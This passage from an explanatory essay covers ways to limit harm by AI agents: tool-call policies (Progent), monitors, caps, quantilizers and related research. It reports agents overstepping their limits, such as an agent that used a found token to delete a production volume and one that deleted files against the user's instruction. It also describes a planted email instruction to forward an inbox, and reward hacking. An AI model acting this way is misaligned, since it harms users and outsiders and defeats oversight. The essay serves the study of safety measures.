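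A Progent policy is a list of rules about tools and their arguments. For example, a rule might allow the agent to post a message only if the recipient is Alice. If no rule allows a call, Progent blocks it. The check only matches names and values, so the agent's reasoning doesn't affect whether a given call is allowed.

A language model writes the policy and proposes updates as the task goes on. In the example that Shi and colleagues give, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list that is in an email:

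1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's chat account. The model proposes allowing the agent to read emails and post messages.
3. A *solver*, a program that decides logical questions, works out whether the new policy allows any call that the old one forbade. It does, so the update needs approval.
4. The agent learns that the user's chat name is "alice", and the model proposes allowing messages only to that name. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect at once.
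5. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the model falls for it and proposes allowing outgoing email, the solver again detects new permissions, and the approver can refuse.

Without approval, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, much as a learned person detector should only be able to lower a robot arm's speed limit.

AgentDojo and ASB are benchmarks that test agents against attacks such as planted instructions. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. ASB was harder to defend: 70.3% of attacks succeeded there without Progent, and 3.9% still did with it. Shi and colleagues report that the agents remained about as useful as before, and that only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval. The number of tasks an agent fails to complete depends on who approves expansions. If Progent automatically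 refused them all, the agent in the example could not read the emails it has to summarise, but if it approved them all, the planted instruction could succeed.

These are good results against attackers, but nobody attacked Replit's agent or PocketOS's, and the benchmarks don't measure how often a policy would stop an agent's own mistakes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent checks only tool calls, so harmful text in the agent's answer passes through. It adds that the updates depend on a language model to filter out malicious instructions. The solver now removes much of that dependence if the approver is attentive.

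Limits are also harder to enforce on general-purpose tools. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion as a web request from the command line, where the same request can take many forms. A rule that allows the command line but blocks deletions has to recognise all of them. It is better to put the limit in the storage service, which receives the actual deletion request however the agent wrote it.

### Caps and model-based monitors

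Companies can also have a second language model read each proposed action and block those that look harmful. This monitor can catch harm that a limit on spending or the number of actions would miss, such as a polite email that gives away a trade secret. But its protection depends on perceiving the world correctly, as with the camera above the bench.

The PocketOS request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, so a monitor that saw the agent working in staging could easily have mistaken the volume for a staging one, as the agent did. A permission check at Railway would have compared the token with the volume's actual environment.

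Even a good monitor misses some disastrous calls. Suppose agents at a large company perform 100,000 tasks a day, one task in 10,000 includes a disastrous call, and the monitor catches 99% of those calls. One still gets through every ten days on average. If the agents have no permission to make the call, none gets through. A monitor is therefore most useful when combined with a cap, where it can reduce the smaller accidents that the cap still allows.

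### No table of tolerable harm

A robot designer can look up the force limit for contact with a person's face, which is 65 newtons, but there is no agreed limit on how many customer records a software agent may delete or how many strangers it may email. Even in finance, where limits can be set in money, Rule 15c3-5 requires "appropriate" thresholds without giving a dollar amount, so each broker chooses its own.

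A company would find it hard to derive a cap from the loss it can afford, because the harm from losing a record varies far more between records than pain thresholds vary between people. If replacing a lost record costs $20 and the company can absorb a loss of $10,000, the cap would be 500 records. But 500 lines from an old activity log may be worth nothing, while a single line in a hospital database may be the only note of a patient's allergy.

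The company's own tolerance for loss may also be the wrong measure. Much of the disruption at PocketOS affected rental businesses that had never chosen to use the agent. A table of limits for software agents would have to count losses to outsiders, just as the robot limits are based on the pain of the person hit. It would probably also need separate values for different kinds of data.

Until such a table exists, reversibility may be the most practical substitute, because engineers can test whether a deleted database can be fully restored even if they haven't agreed on what it is worth.

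### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

A software limit is a setting, file or permission on a computer, and it holds only while the agent can't change it. A robot arm with a weak motor doesn't pose this problem, because it can't give itself a stronger one. In tests without active defenders, current frontier models have broken into simulated company networks without human help, so a company can't assume that an agent can't reach a limit just because it has no official access to it.

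The agent at PocketOS didn't need that skill because it found a working token in a file. When engineers list what an agent can reach, they have to include every password and token on the machines it can read. In the formal condition, a forgotten token adds actions to the permitted set *L* without anyone deciding to.

Limits built into the agent's own software are weaker still. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which Cursor's agent deleted files and shut down programs that were running after the user told it not to run anything. A member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the mode that was supposed to restrict the agent to planning.

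Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to keep its financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so a customer who trades through the broker cannot raise the limit on its own orders. The equivalent for a software agent is a limit kept on a separate system, run by people whose passwords the agent never handles. The agent may request a higher limit but has no command to raise it.

Some limits need no trusted software on the agent's side. A prepaid card with $100 on it caps spending at $100, as long as the issuer declines any charge beyond that. A backup disk on a shelf is closer to the weak motor, because no command can erase it until somebody plugs it in. But an agent can still destroy any work done since the last backup, which is up to a week of work if backups are weekly.

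## Quantilizers: a bound that holds whatever the agent believes

Caps on money, records or messages each cover one kind of harm, and no table lists how much of each to allow. A *quantilizer* is a theoretical agent design that avoids this problem by capping how much more likely the agent is to take an action than a trusted source, such as a careful engineer, would be. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper for a 2016 workshop, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her paper.

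Taylor wanted an alternative to the *maximiser*, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimated value. A maximiser is very sensitive to its own mistakes, because an action whose value it badly overestimates tends to rank first. MIRI gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

### How a quantilizer chooses

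1. A *base distribution* *D* gives the probability that the trusted source would take each action in the current situation.
2. The agent ranks the actions by its own estimate of their value.
3. It keeps the top fraction *q*, measured by base probability, and discards the rest.
4. It picks at random from the actions it kept, in proportion to their base probabilities.

With *q* = 1, the agent imitates the base. As *q* approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions the base might take.

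Suppose a coding agent runs into a login problem and wrongly believes that a storage volume holds only test data, as the agent at PocketOS did. The base describes what trusted engineers would do, and *q* is 1%.

| Action | Agent's estimate of value | Base | Quantilizer | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a colleague | 3 | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Request new login details | 6 | 29% | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuild the login service | 8 | 0.9999% | 99.99% | 0 |
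| Delete the volume | 10 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 100% |

One in a million actions drawn from the base distribution is disastrous, in this case deleting the volume. Because of a false belief, the agent ranks this action highest. The maximiser is therefore certain to take it, while the quantilizer has a one in ten thousand chance of doing so.

### The proof

The actions that the agent keeps have a total base probability of *q*, so dividing by *q* makes their probabilities add up to 1. An action at the cut-off may keep only part of its base probability. If several actions tie there, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shares out the remainder in proportion to the base. Writing *Q*(*a*) for the probability that the quantilizer takes action *a*, we therefore have

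*Q*(*a*) ≤ *D*(*a*)/*q* for every action *a*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that the action really causes, which can't be negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *D*(*a*)*c*(*a*).

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. This bound doesn't depend on the agent's estimates of value, which determine which actions it can choose but can't raise any action's probability above 1/*q* times its base probability. At worst, a false world model places every harmful action at the top of the ranking, as in the table.

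The proof works for any measure of harm, so nobody has to decide in advance whether to count dollars, records or injuries. But it bounds only the average harm, and only relative to the base. Unlike a force cap, which makes every permitted movement harmless, a quantilizer still deletes the volume occasionally. If a million agents faced the choice in the table, about 100 would delete it.

A cap on each action's probability is also hard to replace with something looser. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) considers agents that maximise a weighted sum of estimated value and resemblance to human behaviour. Such an agent usually settles on one action. If people take that action once in a thousand times, the agent makes it a thousand times as likely, along with any hidden harm it causes.

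The bound also requires that harm can't be negative. Suppose half of the base's actions have a hidden harm of 100 and the other half a hidden benefit of 100. The base's average net harm is zero, but a quantilizer that happens to select only the harmful half does 100 units of harm. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee. A designer can avoid the problem by counting harms without subtracting benefits, but the base then has to be safe by that stricter count.

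### From one decision to a thousand

An agent that works for an hour makes many choices, and the bound for the whole hour depends on what the designer can assume about the base distribution.

Suppose first that the base takes a disastrous action at most once in a million times from every state the agent reaches, including strange states that the agent's own earlier choices produced. The quantilizer's risk per step is then at most one in ten thousand. These risks add up, so the bound is 1% after 100 steps. After 10,000 steps it reaches 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

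A more realistic assumption is that the base is safe along the paths it usually takes. The agent can make each step up to 1/*q* times as likely, so it can make a path of *n* steps up to (1/*q*)ⁿ times as likely. In the PocketOS case, suppose one engineer in a hundred would search unrelated files for a token, one in a hundred of those would use it on the cloud provider, and one in a hundred of those would delete the volume. The base then deletes the volume one time in a million. But an agent with *q* = 0.01 picks from the top 1% of the base's choices at each step, so if it ranks each of these actions highest, it always takes all three.

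MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One remedy is to treat a whole plan as a single action and quantilize once. The three-step plan then has a probability of at most one in ten thousand. But the agent has far less room to improve on the base, because the factor of 100 must cover the entire plan. Over 100 steps, that lets the probability of each step increase by less than 5% on average.

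### Whether a safe base exists

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilization to picking a random apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. It leaves open how to estimate the expected error or choose an acceptable level of risk. In the analogy, that would mean knowing how many apples are rotten.

The base must also be safe in the agent's actual situation, so perception can matter again. Suppose the base describes what engineers do when a screen labels a volume as test data. If the label is wrong, many of them might delete the volume. If one in five would, the bound on the probability of deletion is 20, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The quantilizer tolerates any error in the agent's beliefs about consequences, but it doesn't protect against a false reading that would also mislead the trusted people. A base of engineers who always check the volume's identifier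 first would be much safer.

Nobody can write down the probability of every human action, so a designer would probably train a model to imitate people. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, describes a simple way to quantilize such a model by sampling several answers and returning the best one. The cap still holds because an action can be returned only if it is among the samples, so with 100 samples its probability is at most 100 times what the model assigns it. Jermyn warns that some rarer samples may imitate an untrustworthy source, such as a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

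Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, make a more basic objection to learned bases. In a new situation, a careful imitator has no evidence to rule out actions that the people it imitates would never take, so it has to give those actions some probability, which an optimiser can exploit. Simple behaviours are especially hard to rule out. Cohen and colleagues prove that once something simple and unprecedented happens, an agent can follow a near-optimal policy while staying close to an idealised imitator. More training data reduces this problem only extremely slowly.

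Their theorem and experiment measure closeness by *KL divergence*, which takes the ratio of the agent's probability to the base's for each action the agent takes, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. When *q* is 1%, a quantilizer's KL divergence from the base is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms.

In the experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing either. With 10 nats, it partly succeeded in doing this. A budget of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the base model does in one of 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers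 behaves this way. A second language model rated the base model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons.

The agent used much of its budget on the first few replies. After that, staying silent used little of it, because the base model continued the pattern of silence. This is an example of the multi-step weakness, since the base model behaved sensibly only in conversations that had started sensibly.

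Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the trusted person assigns to it. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to take an action, so a cap relative to the imitator is also a cap relative to the person. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability, which becomes rare over time. The method takes too much computation to run exactly, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

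*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) applies a similar idea to several models when nobody knows which ones are safe. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model, then accepts it with a probability that depends on the *s* lowest probabilities the models assign to it. In each round, the chance of returning a given answer is the average of those *s* probabilities, which can't exceed the average over the *s* safest models. With at most *R* rounds, the total risk is therefore at most *R* times the average risk of the *s* safest models. If the models disagree too much, the algorithm returns nothing. The resulting distribution could serve as a base for a quantilizer, but the method doesn't help if nearly all the models share a flaw.

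### What the cap costs

The cap applies to brilliant actions as well as disastrous ones. If a person would think of a certain drug design once in a billion attempts, a 1% quantilizer finds it at most once in ten million. Finding it reliably requires lowering *q* to about one in a billion, and the cap then no longer prevents a one-in-a-million disaster from becoming certain. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer gains power over its base only by becoming more dangerous. Sampling also takes more computation as *q* falls, because halving *q* doubles the number of answers to generate and compare.

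In his 2019 post *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that the method suits tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, and where people's instructions and demonstrations together convey everything important. He considers it an open question whether any really valuable task meets both conditions.

Carey's experiments gave mixed results. He trained agents on three simulated tasks with a deliberately flawed reward. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel without falling. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better by the true measure. But only the hopping robot with *q* at 1% clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. The theoretical guarantee covered only one of those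 two, a pinball game, and even there the exact bound didn't apply because the agents were networks that approximated a quantilizer.

LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design that someone could build.

### Setting the cap from data

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the idea of a capped ratio practical. The method starts with a safe policy, an untested optimised policy and a level of risk that the user accepts. It caps the optimised policy's probability for each action at β times the safe policy's, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The number β corresponds roughly to 1/*q*.

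The method chooses β from records of what happened under the safe policy. It starts with a small β and raises it in steps, each time reweighting the records to estimate the new policy's risk and adding an allowance for a worst-case next action. It stops before this estimate exceeds the accepted level. The expected loss stays within that level plus a small term, which depends on how much β would change if one record were different.

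In one test, a language model proposed sequences for a simulated molecular design task in which many sequences are infeasible. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. A moderate cap kept that rate down and slightly improved the best designs, because the model wasted fewer attempts.

That cap still tolerated a failure rate above 60%, which is acceptable for a simulated molecule. Rare disasters are much harder to handle this way. Certifying a risk of one in ten thousand takes about 10,000 records just to cover the allowance for the next action, even if the new policy barely differs from the old one. The guarantee is also an average over situations, and it assumes that their mix stays the same.

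Researchers disagree about whether keeping an agent close to a trusted policy is the right constraint. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that such methods often failed either to avoid exploiting a flawed reward or to learn the best policy. Its alternative uses forecasts instead of a trusted policy to reject individual training updates. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains an agent for the worst case among all true rewards that have a set correlation with the flawed one. In five environments, its agents did better in the worst case than agents trained with ORPO, an earlier method that keeps the agent near a reference policy. Both may perform better than a quantilizer, but the first relies on accurate forecasts and the second on an assumed correlation.

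*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a way to make the agent itself cautious. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a hugely negative reward possible. After a long run of good rewards, it avoids new schemes that could plausibly lead to the negative one. When its predicted value falls below a threshold, it hands control to a safe mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own policy never triggers a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has. The protection still depends on the agent's beliefs, because its predictions determine when it hands over control, but the proof covers how those beliefs develop.

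### Attainable utility preservation

Other proposals rely on a model of the world more directly. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, penalises an agent for changing what it could achieve later. The designer picks *n* auxiliary goals, and the agent subtracts from its reward

(λ/*n*) Σ |*V*ᵢ(*a*) − *V*ᵢ(nothing)|.

Here *V*ᵢ(*a*) is how well the agent expects it could pursue goal *i* after action *a*, *V*ᵢ(nothing) is the same estimate after doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Breaking a vase removes options that depend on the vase, so the agent loses reward even if nobody mentioned vases. In small simulated worlds, randomly chosen auxiliary goals were enough to make agents avoid many irreversible side effects.

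Unlike a quantilizer, the method has the advantage of needing no record of human behaviour. But the agent has to estimate every *V*ᵢ. Suppose one auxiliary goal is to look up a customer's booking, worth 10 points. An agent that mistakes the live volume for test data expects the 10 points to be available whether or not it deletes the volume, so the penalty is zero. Deleting it actually reduces the value from 10 to 0. The penalty disappears because of the same false belief that makes the action dangerous. The method also compares each action with doing nothing, so doing nothing has to be harmless, which it isn't for an aircraft in a dive.

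### Guaranteed safe AI

*Guaranteed safe AI*, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out in 2024, relies on a world model and tries to make that model trustworthy. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model. People can inspect the world model separately from the AI, so a mistaken belief inside the AI doesn't affect the proof.

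Suppose a proof limits the risk to one in a million whenever the world model is right, but the model omits something important in one situation out of a thousand. The total risk could then be slightly over one in a thousand, and a better proof would hardly reduce it.

In a 2024 critique, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs concern symbols, and that nobody can model people, living cells or whole societies in enough detail for a proof to give a strong guarantee about the physical world. He added that it is difficult to measure the world's current state accurately enough to apply such a model. RSS, the best-known proof about self-driving cars, has the same problem when a sensor misses a stationary car.

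Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied in 2025 that the approach doesn't require a complete or perfect model. The model has to cover only the task at hand, and it can include uncertainty, for instance by allowing a range of outcomes where nobody can predict a single one.

This answer is convincing for some machines. A model of a robot arm's workspace can leave the position of a person's hand unspecified, and the verifier can then check that contact stays below the force limit wherever the hand is. This proof gives an ordinary perception-independent limit. The answer is weaker for an agent that can email anyone, because if the model allows for every possible reaction to an email, the verifier would probably not approve sending one.
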